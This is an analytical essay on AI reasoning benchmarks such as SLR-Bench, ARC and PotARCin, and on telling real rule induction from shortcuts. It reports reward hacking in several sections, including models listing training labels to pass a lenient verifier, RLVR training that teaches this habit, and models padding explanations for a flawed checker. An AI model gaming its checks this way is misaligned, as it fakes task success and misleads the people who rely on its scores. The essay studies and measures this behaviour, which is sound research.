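The choice of check changes the ranking. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, would score slightly higher than GPT-5 under the extensional check alone, but it is 35 points behind under both checks. SLR-Bench's published scores don't show this error. GPT-5 nano scored only 2% on the hardest quarter of the tasks, so SLR-Bench almost certainly didn't count its lists as correct.

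GPT-5 nano also produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts, so overall averages mostly describe one small model. GPT-5 produced only four.

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks. Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. (The rows of their table add up to 41 and 459.) Each half of the benchmark has 8,000 answers, so the rates are 0.5% and 5.7%. The difference remains when GPT-5 nano is excluded, with rates of about 0.05% and 1.7%.

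They suggest that models turn to listing when induction becomes too demanding. The counts alone exaggerate this, because a model that solves a task doesn't need to list. Between levels 6–10 and levels 16–20, GPT-5 nano's shortcuts rose fivefold, from 37 to 184, but the number of tasks it failed to solve nearly quadrupled, from about 65 to 242. Its rate of listing on unsolved tasks rose only from 57% to 76%. Most of the increase in shortcuts came from the model failing more often, and a smaller part from it listing more often when it failed.

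For GPT-5 mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (the table's entries add up to 83). As a share of tasks, this is a rise from 0% to about 8%. More frequent failure can't explain the rise, because the model solved more tasks as its effort increased. Perhaps a model has to test its own rule and find that it fails before it considers an alternative. At low effort, it may submit a wrong rule without checking it.

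However, this pattern doesn't hold for every model. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, maintained by the Darmstadt group behind the test, extends the results to 56 models or settings. GPT-5 nano and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B both produced fewer shortcuts at high effort than at medium. At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5 nano produced 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts, and GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

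### Training the same model against two verifiers

These comparisons can't establish why some models list, because the models differ in many ways. Helff and colleagues therefore took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had not yet gone through RLVR and trained two copies on SLR-Bench with the standard Olmo 3 pipeline. One copy was rewarded using the extensional check and the other using the isomorphic check, with everything else the same. Each run lasted about 500 steps, or roughly 48 hours on 64 high-end graphics processors. Throughout both runs, they recorded the reward each check would have given.

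In the extensional run, the extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. If each answer scored either 10 or 0, about 35% of the model's answers were shortcuts by then. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a hard task. Nine attempt a rule, of which one is correct, and the tenth lists the labels. Under the extensional check two answers earn 1 and eight earn 0, for an average of 0.2. A common training method reinforces each answer according to its reward minus the group's average. The list gets +0.8, while the nine attempts at a rule get

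(0.8 − 8 × 0.2) / 9 ≈ −0.09

on average. Training therefore makes listing more likely and attempting a rule less likely. On an easy task where all nine rules are correct, every answer earns the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the isomorphic check, the list on the hard task earns 0 and the average falls to 0.1. The list now gets −0.1, and the attempts at a rule get about +0.01 on average.

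The experiment is good evidence that rewarding answers on an extensional check can teach a model to list labels. The isomorphic run is useful mainly as a control, since the model was unlikely to adopt a strategy that never earned full reward. It shows that nothing else in the pipeline or the tasks was enough to produce listing. The main weakness is that each verifier apparently had only one run. A model has to produce a list by chance before training can reinforce it, so the timing and size of the gap might vary considerably between runs.

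*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a different task, with more verifiers. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a computer security policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the facts that determined the decision. The researchers could calculate exactly which facts mattered, so they could compare an exact verifier with seven kinds of flawed verifier.

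One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight facts when only three mattered. The model's score from the flawed verifier reached 0.94 out of 1, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87. The harm from the flawed verifier recurred in all ten replication runs, though its size varied and it was statistically clear in only seven.

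Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. It soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A verifier that confused closely related facts did little or no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models exploit a verifier when it gives too much credit for something they can do. The extensional check on trains fits this description, because it gives too much credit for lists and any model can copy labels from its prompt.

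### Does reinforcement learning explain the differences between models?

Helff and colleagues go further and describe listing as specific to models trained with RLVR. The training experiment shows that RLVR with an extensional check can cause listing, but it doesn't show that this explains GPT-5's behaviour, because they could only presume how OpenAI trained its models.

Weakness doesn't convincingly explain why GPT-4o, one of the older models, took no shortcuts. It wrote valid Prolog every time but failed to solve about 68% of the tasks, so it had more opportunities than GPT-5 to list labels instead of finding a rule. It was well able to copy the labels but never did so in 1,000 tasks, so its true rate is very likely below 0.3%.

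The objection is stronger for Ministral. The 14-billion-parameter version wrote valid Prolog on only 50% of the tasks and solved 47%, so it gave a valid but wrong answer on only about 30 of 1,000 tasks. Its zero is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had to submit something on the tasks where it wrote no valid Prolog.

GPT-4o also differs from GPT-5 in ways other than RLVR. It doesn't reason at length before answering, so it may never detect that its rule is wrong. Other reasoning models are a better comparison, and the leaderboard is evidence against the general claim. In a copy stored in July 2026, 30 of the 56 entries have no shortcuts. These include recent models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, whose developers probably also used some form of reinforcement learning. Two of the three Olmo models in the original study also had no shortcuts, although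 they were trained with RLVR.

By my count, OpenAI's models, including its open-weight ones, produced 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts on the leaderboard, or 97%. This suggests that listing depends on something more specific than RLVR, such as training on tasks whose checker accepts lists. A company that used such tasks could easily produce several models with the same behavior.

Not all OpenAI models list the labels. o3 Mini did so on 140 tasks, about 37% of those it failed to solve. GPT-5.4 Mini, a newer model, never did, although it solved only slightly more tasks (66% compared with 62%). Greater ability can't explain this difference, because GPT-5.4 Mini still had about 340 unsolved tasks where it could have listed the labels. OpenAI may have changed its verifiers or trained the model not to list labels, but it's impossible to tell which from the leaderboard.

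Models may also differ in how readily they pick up such habits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, so they also fine-tuned models on examples of it. After fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS models carried the hacking over to other coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. GPT-OSS also has more shortcuts on the leaderboard than any other open-weight family, but the leaderboard uses different tasks and the match could be a coincidence.

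The best evidence that longer RLVR increases listing comes from the Olmo models, whose training is public. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR with the same set-up, produced 13. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But the longer-trained model also solved only 81% of the easiest quarter of the tasks, down from 99%, so the extra training changed more than how often the model lists.

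Newer models may rarely need to list. In *ALBI* (2026), which has a language model propose rules and revise them after testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro solved all 30 standard ILP tasks. GPT-5.4 Pro needed an average of only 1.4 rounds. The July leaderboard includes neither model, nor any frontier model released since, so it can't show whether the strongest current models list when they fail.

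### Whether a list is a deliberate shortcut

Ambiguity in the prompt doesn't fully explain why a model lists labels. The prompt requires a rule with a body, which a plain list lacks, and it requires the shortest rule, which a disguised list of ten cars is not. However, it doesn't require the rule to apply to new trains, and it does require the rule to separate the listed ones. A model that can't find a general rule might therefore submit a list as the best available answer.

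Helff and colleagues find the disguised lists especially worrying because they look like real rules and might reflect pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model is trying to follow the format. The prompt requires an "if" rule that uses only the listed kinds of fact, and a disguised list meets that requirement while a plain list doesn't.

They also suggest that larger models list deliberately, as a fallback when a task is too hard. For GPT-5, the evidence is four answers, and they had no access to its reasoning. As they acknowledge, IPT can't distinguish an explicit strategy from a pattern that emerges without one. Some models put object names into their rules out of confusion. Helff, Omar and colleagues found this in very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, and attributed it to copying from the prompt instead of reasoning. IPT wouldn't have counted those answers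 as shortcuts, because they didn't pass the first check.

### False rules that survive renaming

IPT detects answers that depend on the names of objects, but an unintended rule about attributes passes both checks. The long-car rule from earlier is an example:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_len(C, long).`

If the red car in the two-train example is also long and the blue car is short, this rule gives the right labels. Renaming the objects doesn't change the labels it gives, because the car now called c1 is still long.

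Such coincidences are unlikely in levels 1 to 5 of SLR-Bench, because the two trains in each matched pair differ only in what matters to the rule. They can occur from level 6, which has six trains. With 40 independent, balanced features, the earlier formula would give an average of 1.25 coincidental rules at that level (80/64). Higher levels have more trains, but their rules are also longer, which means there are far more candidates.

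There is some evidence that such rules pass the check. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to turn language models' reasoning into stand-alone rule-finding programs, and compared these with language models on SLR-Bench. For five of the systems tested, the accepted rules averaged 0.35 to 1.09 fewer conditions than the rules that generated the tasks. A shorter rule that fits every train may have omitted a condition that mattered. This evidence is only suggestive, because the shorter rule may also be equivalent to the original, and any label lists that passed would lower the average too.

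A model can write a lookup table without naming any trains. Suppose one eastbound train has a single short red car, another has a single long blue car, and no westbound train matches either description. The rule "a train goes east if it has a short red car or a long blue car" may only describe those two trains. With enough attributes, a solver could describe every eastbound train this way, and the result would pass the renaming test as a real rule does.

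*INDUCTION*, a benchmark by Batzoglou (2026), shows that models write rules of this kind. Each problem presents several small worlds of objects with properties and relations, and marks some of the objects. The model must write one logical formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. The formula language has no names for objects, so a formula cannot list them by name, and every answer would survive renaming. Even so, some answers fit the examples by splitting them into many special cases.

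Batzoglou identifies these answers by their length. In the version where some facts are hidden, GPT-5.4 gave a valid formula for 93.5% of the problems, but only 64.0% of its answers were both valid and no more than 25 symbols longer than the intended formula. Nearly a third of its valid formulas therefore exceeded that limit. This version is lenient because a formula counts as valid if some way of filling in the hidden facts makes it fit. However, in tests on new worlds labelled using the intended formula, compact formulas did far better than long ones.

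Length is a useful warning sign for case-by-case rules, but it wouldn't help detect the rule about long cars, which is as long as the rule about red ones. Telling those two apart requires new trains that they label differently. SLR-Bench could easily supply these, since its generator has the intended rule and can label as many new trains as needed. The accuracy that Helff and colleagues describe as requiring genuine rule induction is measured only on the listed trains and their renamed copies, so it is an upper limit on how often the models found the intended rule.

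## Re-running the model on altered tasks and more test inputs

Helff and colleagues asked the model for one answer and checked it on two versions of the task. This works when the answer is a rule that a program can run. The answer to an ARC task is usually a grid, which can't be tested on another version, so a tester has to alter the task, give it to the model as a new problem, and see whether the model still succeeds.

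Re-checking a model's old rule on an altered task can give a different result from re-running the model on it. In the earlier row task, 2 5 8 becomes 5 and 1 4 6 becomes 4. A model might solve this by picking the middle-sized number. If the tester then swaps colours 5 and 9 throughout, the first demonstration turns 2 9 8 into 9. Re-checking the old rule exposes the shortcut, because the middle-sized number is now 8. But a model that meets the altered task as a new problem will probably notice that "middle-sized" doesn't fit and pick the middle cell instead, so it passes both versions despite using a shortcut on the first. Passing a re-run is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut than finding that the original rule still works.

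A model's answers can also vary between runs on the same task. When Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on identical items, it produced the correct grid in some runs but not others for 19% of the items. To interpret a difference in scores between two versions of a task, a tester needs to know how much the score varies across runs of the same version.

### Changes that should not matter

A tester can permute an ARC task's colours, replace its digits with other symbols, or rotate or reflect its grids without changing the task's logic, as long as the same change applies to the demonstrations, the test input and the expected output. If black stays as the background, the other nine colours can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways. Rotations and reflections give eight orientations, so one task has up to 2.9 million equivalent versions.

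*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) distinguishes collections such as AugARC, which rotates existing tasks, from generators such as RE-ARC and ARC-GEN. A rotated copy contains the same evidence as the original, so a lower score on it can't be due to a generator that implements the rule incorrectly, as it can be with RE-ARC.

However, a change that leaves a task equally easy to solve from a picture can make it harder to solve from text. A horizontal line of four green cells appears in the text as 3 3 3 3. After a quarter turn, the four 3s are in different rows with other cells between them, and a model might miss the line even if it never relied on a shortcut. Rotation can also make a rule less natural, for example by turning "objects fall to the bottom" into "objects slide to the left".

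A drop in score shows that something in the original presentation was helping the model. That could be a shortcut based on the digits, a memory of the published task, or a format the model reads more easily. The average can also hide some of the effect. If a change makes 15 tasks harder and 10 easier, the net loss is only five, so testers should report gains and losses separately.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

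After finding many rules about the order of the digits in ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues tried removing the digits. They took the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 (400 tasks) and ARC-AGI-2 (120 tasks) and replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or similar symbol, such as ! for 0, @ for 3 and # for 4. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version, at medium reasoning effort and with the usual prompt.

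| Test set | Pass | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is clearly real, since it is nearly the same in both passes and much larger than the roughly 4-point difference between two passes with the same encoding. The result for ARC-AGI-2 is less certain because the drop was only about seven tasks in the first pass and twelve in the second.

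Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have trained on ARC tasks and overfitted to the digits, and that they may be using numerical shortcuts like those in the ConceptARC study. The standard score would then overstate how well the models solve such puzzles in general. But GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits, so most of its success didn't depend on them.

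The drop has other plausible explanations, including tokenization. A language model receives its input as tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters. A single digit is usually one token, but a tokenizer can merge a punctuation mark with the characters next to it, so that cells no longer line up with tokens. Beger and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, report no control for this.

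General familiarity with numerical arrays could also make the digit version easier, even for a model that had never been trained on an ARC task. Training data contains many arrays of numbers, in code and datasets, but very few arrays of punctuation marks.

The substitution also removes a useful cue. Zero suggests an empty cell, much as black suggests background to a person looking at the picture, but an exclamation mark doesn't suggest empty space. So some of the drop may come from the model losing a cue that people have when they solve the same tasks.

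Finally, the tasks and their answers were public. A model that had memorised a solution as a grid of digits would be less able to recognise or reproduce that solution in symbols, whether or not it used numerical shortcuts on unfamiliar tasks.

Further tests could separate these explanations:

| Test | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Permute the digits but keep black as 0 | Tokens and the general format stay the same, so a drop would point to numerical shortcuts or memory of the tasks |
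| Replace the digits with symbols that are each a single token | If the drop disappears, tokenization was probably the cause |
| Use symbols but state which one is the background | If the drop shrinks, the model was relying on 0 to identify empty cells |
| Compare digits and symbols on unpublished tasks | A drop that remains can't come from memory of particular tasks |

The experiment also covers only one model at one setting. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest effort, more than twice its score in the table. With more reasoning, it might have handled the symbols better. Newer models are also far more accurate. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for that model, and nobody seems to have published a symbol test on a model this accurate.

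### Evidence of training on ARC data

Beger and colleagues' explanation assumes that GPT-5.2 was trained on ARC tasks. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. The developers of some other models have said more.

The best-known case is the preview version of o3, which set a record on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI trained this version on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the ARC data had helped.

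ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the share as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which would be more tasks. It adds that OpenAI did not train the released o3 directly on ARC, although some indirect exposure was likely. The preview scored 76% on the hidden tasks at its lower compute setting, and the released o3 scored 53% on the same tasks at medium effort. This gap doesn't measure the benefit of ARC data either, because the released o3 was a different model and had less compute per task.

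Anthropic has similarly disclosed that it trained Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. On private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 69.2%. Targeted training on ARC-AGI-2 can't explain that rise, but both models had already been trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which have the same format.

For Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the evidence comes from the model's reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) gave it tasks as arrays of integers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and identified 6 as magenta, matching the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours, but not which number each one stands for, would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

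This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included material about ARC, but much weaker evidence that Google deliberately trained for the benchmark, because public code and papers also contain the colour mapping. ARC Prize believes models are overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but says it can't tell whether the overfitting is incidental or intentional, or how much it helps.

Such training could even raise scores on private tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the same foundation, describes how. A model generates new ARC-style tasks and solves them, a verifier checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. With millions of tasks, the model would have practised something close to almost any private task that resembles the public ones. The foundation believes that something like this has happened to both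 benchmarks. However, its published example, the Gemini colour mapping, shows that the model was exposed to ARC but doesn't show that it was trained on generated tasks.

Some open projects train this way and say so. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes training on all 1,920 public tasks from the two benchmarks, including both evaluation sets, with the test answers added as extra demonstrations. Some runs also used 95,993 synthetic tasks. This is reasonable preparation for a competition with hidden tasks, but it makes the model's score on the public sets meaningless.

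New tasks provide indirect evidence of exposure to the original ones. Like Qwen3.5-27B, other models did worse on ConceptARC-100 than on the original ConceptARC. The eight open-weight reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested on both averaged 54.4% accuracy on the original and 31.2% on ConceptARC-100.

Exposure to the original tasks may account for part of the drop in accuracy, but the new tasks also look different. In "count" tasks, for example, ConceptARC usually shows the answer as a separate bar, while the new set draws it as stripes over the input grid. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on "count" tasks fell from 91.1% to 33.3%. Without them, its overall accuracy still fell by about 21 points, so this change of format explains little of the overall drop.

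### Why more test inputs help

A tester can also leave the encoding alone and ask for more outputs. Suppose that a shortcut gives the same output as the intended rule on a fraction q of all possible inputs. If the tester draws n test inputs at random, the shortcut passes all of them with probability

qⁿ.

| Agreement with the intended rule | One input | Three inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
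| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |

Most ARC tasks have only one test input, so a shortcut that agrees with the intended rule half the time passes half the time. With ten inputs, it would almost always fail. If a shortcut agrees with the rule 90% of the time, it takes 29 inputs to bring its chance of passing below 5%.

How many shortcuts pass a set of tests depends on how much their agreement with the intended rule varies, as well as on their average agreement. In the ConceptARC study, o3 produced the correct grid for about 55% of the items where it stated an unintended rule. If each of those rules agreed with the intended one on 55% of inputs, only about 0.3% would pass ten tests. But if 55% of the rules always agreed and the rest never did, 55% would pass no matter how many inputs were added. The actual share is probably between these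 two figures.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs vary in ways that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. If the odd colour has the highest number in every demonstration and every test input, a rule that picks the highest number will pass even a thousand tests. Permuting the colours would expose the shortcut with far fewer tests.

### Ten test inputs per task

ConceptARC-100, which Mondorf and colleagues released in November 2026, puts this into practice with ten test inputs for each of its 1,600 tasks. The researchers ran each model three times on all 16,000 test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy:

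| Measure | Qwen3.5-27B | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs solved | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Tasks with at least one input solved | 93.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Tasks with all ten inputs solved | 23.2% | 1.1% |

The last column is for a hypothetical model that has a 63.5% chance of solving any input, whatever the task. It would solve all ten inputs on about 1.1% (0.635¹⁰) of the tasks. Qwen solved all ten about 22 times as often and also failed all ten far more often, so its successes and failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

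Most of the clustering comes from differences between tasks within the same concept. Differences between concepts explain little of it, although Qwen's accuracy ranged from 83.3% on "center" to 33.3% on "count". If each concept had its own accuracy and errors were otherwise independent, Qwen would have solved all ten inputs on only about 3.6% of the tasks.

Passing all ten tests is good evidence that Qwen found the intended rule, or something very close to it, on the 23.2% of tasks it fully solved, because a shortcut that works half the time would almost never pass all ten. The average accuracy of 63.5% doesn't show whether Qwen found the rule on any particular task. Two models could both average 63.5%, one by solving every input on 63.5% of the tasks and the other by solving six or seven of the ten inputs on every task.

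Most of the tasks that Qwen failed to complete were probably solvable. On 68.9% of all the tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten inputs, though different models may have solved different inputs. For the other 31.1%, the main evidence of solvability is the manual review described earlier.

### Separating shortcuts from slips

Qwen solved some but not all of the inputs on 70.0% of the tasks. Its overall average implies that it got about 58% of the inputs right on these tasks. A model could get this result by using a shortcut that agrees with the intended rule on a little over half the inputs, or by finding the intended rule but often making mistakes in applying it.

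The ten answers may not reflect a single rule. Mondorf and colleagues say that models often fail to apply the inferred rule consistently. But Qwen answered each input in a separate response and had to infer the rule again each time, so it might have found the intended rule in six responses and a shortcut in the other four. A few failures may involve neither rule, because responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable grid also counted as wrong.

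Even occasional slips in applying a rule greatly reduce the share of tasks fully solved when all ten grids must be right. In the ConceptARC study, o3 produced the correct grid for 96% of the text items where it stated the intended rule. A model that always found the rule and applied it correctly 96% of the time would fully solve 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's figure was a little over three-quarters, partly because of formatting errors. At that rate, a model that always found the rule would fully solve fewer than one task in ten. We therefore can't tell from Qwen's 23.2% alone how often it missed the rule.

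Running the model several times on each input helps separate shortcuts from slips. A shortcut that the model uses consistently will fail on the same inputs in every run, usually with the same wrong grid, whereas slips should vary. Taking the most common grid across runs would correct many slips but none of the shortcut's errors. The test isn't conclusive, since a large or crowded grid may cause slips in every run, and a model may switch between rules.

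The wrong grids are also informative. LeGris and colleagues found that people's wrong answers to ARC tasks often match a program simpler than the intended one. In one task, the solver must copy the contents of a frame in whichever of eight orientations matches some coloured cells scattered around it. A simpler program always uses the same orientation, so it doesn't need fourteen of the intended program's lines.

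If all eight orientations were equally common, the simpler rule would be right on one input in eight. Its wrong answers would have the right contents in the wrong orientation, while an error in applying the intended rule would more often leave a cell or two wrong in an otherwise correct grid.

### Giving a small model more demonstrations

Another approach is to add demonstrations and see whether the failures disappear. Extra demonstrations rule out more shortcuts, since a shortcut that agrees with the intended rule on 90% of inputs fits three random demonstrations 73% of the time but fits 24 only 8% of the time. If the model already knows the rule but makes mistakes applying it, extra demonstrations should help much less.

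Mondorf and colleagues did this with VARC, a neural network that processes grids as images and has about 18 million parameters, compared with Qwen's 27 billion. They trained it from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 tasks. For each task, the network learned a list of numbers meant to encode the rule, which it then used on the ten test inputs.

With three demonstrations per task, VARC solved 17.6% of the inputs and all ten on 2% of the tasks. The researchers then generated more demonstrations, retrained VARC with 24 per task, and tested it on the same inputs. It solved 77.4% of the inputs and all ten on 58.3% of the tasks, more than any of the reasoning models.

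The result shows that a network of this size can represent and apply most of the rules, so its failures with three demonstrations came mainly from what it had learned, not from a fixed limit on its ability to draw the output grids. This fits the researchers' suggestion that it had learned partial rules or shortcuts.

However, the second network trained on eight times as many examples in total, 38,400 instead of 4,800. Because VARC started with no knowledge, the extra examples could also have taught it general skills, such as how to move an object without distorting it. Training on 200 tasks with 24 demonstrations each would keep the total at 4,800. If VARC still did much better than with three demonstrations per task, the improvement would have to come from more evidence about each rule.

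The experiment is also weak evidence about why Qwen fails. A reasoning model has learned a great deal before it sees the task, so three examples may be enough for it to pick out a rule that VARC can't pick out from the same three. This would be simple to test, because the generator can supply 24 demonstrations for the prompt. If Qwen then solved all ten inputs on many more tasks, a lack of evidence about the rules would explain much of its inconsistency. If it didn't, slips would become a more likely explanation, although the longer prompt might itself cause some.

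## Asking the model to use the rule in other ways

For every test input in ConceptARC-100, the model must produce an output grid. Someone who has worked out a rule can usually also spot a pair of grids that breaks it, correct the mistake, or work back from an output to an input that would produce it. If a model produces the right output grid but can't do these other things, it may not have found the rule. Researchers tried this kind of test on ordinary concepts, such as rhyme schemes, before applying it to ARC.

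### Potemkin understanding

An exam can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a benchmark made for people therefore supports a claim about a model's understanding only if models misunderstand in the ways people do.

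Their argument has a formal version. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every string it treats as valid (a definition or an example, say) and 0 to every other string. Let f* be the correct interpretation and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that, for any f in Fₕ,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

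A person who gets the whole keystone set right must have the correct interpretation. But a model might hold an interpretation that no person would, one that is right about every keystone and wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding. Keystones are a valid test for models if every interpretation a model might hold is one a person might also hold.

In one well-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" and, when asked, said that those words don't rhyme.

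To measure how common this is, they asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of the editing tasks, and they misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. The paper reports the classification figure as 55% because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing gives a rate of 100%. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures to undo the doubling, but the paper doubled only the classification figure.

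The post's stronger objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students do memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use the concepts. This doesn't excuse the models' errors, but it weakens the claim that no person would answer that way. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that stating a rule and acting on it were more closely linked in people than in models, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in a problem about causes led people and models to make similar mistakes.

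Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so at most 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent about a concept and still use it badly.

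### Five uses of one ARC rule

PotARCin (Beger et al., September 2026) applies this idea to the 400 tasks in ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC rules have no textbook definitions to memorise, but the models have probably seen many of these tasks.

Each task needs a generator, which produces new pairs of grids, and a verifier, which computes the correct output for any input. The generators come from ARC-GEN, since RE-ARC's sometimes widen a rule beyond what the demonstrations support. The candidate verifiers came from RE-ARC and from three of the top entries in Google's contest for short programs. Beger and colleagues accepted a verifier only if it was right on the task's original examples, about 250 stored ARC-GEN pairs, and 50 freshly generated ones. For six tasks, no candidate passed, so they wrote those verifiers by hand.

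Task a85d4709, described earlier, shows how the five uses work. A row becomes red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the centre and green if it is on the right. Suppose the grey cell is on the left in the first row, on the right in the second and in the centre in the third. The standard ARC question provides this input, and the model must answer with a red row, a green row and a yellow row. PotARCin's questions use the same demonstrations but ask for something else:

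- Write the rule as a program. In ARC's code, black is 0, red 2, green 3, yellow 4 and grey 5, so `[[(2, 4, 3)[row.index(5)]] * 3 for row in grid]` would work. The program must be right on the original examples and on about 300 generated ones. This task has only 27 possible inputs, so the tests probably cover them all.
- Classify five new pairs as valid or invalid. If one of them shows the input above with a red row and two green rows, the model should reject it. It passes only if all five judgements are right.
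- Generate a new valid pair. The model could put every grey cell on the left and make the whole output red.
- Repair a false pair. If the third row of the output is green instead of yellow, the model can recolour that row or move the grey cell in the input. It may change up to 70% of the cells in each grid, which is a loose limit.
- Invert an output. Given a red, a green and a yellow row, the model must work out where the grey cells were.

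Each question starts a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers. It passes the task if it succeeds at all five.

### How the false pairs are made

The classification question would be too easy if the false pairs were random grids, so Beger and colleagues make plausible ones in five ways. The middle column of the table shows what each method might produce for the example above, and the last column gives the share of each method's pairs that the models wrongly accepted on the ARC tasks.

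| Source of the false pair | Possible result | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a different valid pair from the same task | Red, green and green rows | 2–18% |
| A pair from another task with a similar rule | A grid where position determines the colour of a column | 2–40% |
| A wrong answer that a person drew | Coloured columns instead of rows | 8–31% |
| The output of a verifier with a step removed | Only the grey cells change colour | 2–27% |
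| A pair with one patch recoloured | Blue, green and yellow rows | 3–40% |

To find tasks with similar rules, they compared the lists of numbers that a network like VARC had learned for each task. The human errors came from H-ARC, a large collection of people's attempts at ARC tasks. A program then ran the intact verifier on every false pair to check that the pair broke the intended rule. For the repair question, they used only human errors, damaged verifiers and recoloured patches.

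MiniMax M2.5 had the highest error rate for all five methods. Human errors were generally the hardest to detect, probably because people who get a task wrong are often following a related rule or making a small slip.

### Scores on old and new tasks

Beger and colleagues ran five models twice on every task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Standard question | Program | Classify | Generate | Repair | Invert | All five uses |
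|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

The models scored 63% to 89% on the standard question but only 21% to 58% on all five uses. The ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude were almost level on the standard question, but Gemini was about 21 points ahead on all five uses. Kimi came last on the standard question, yet on all five uses it matched Claude and scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax.

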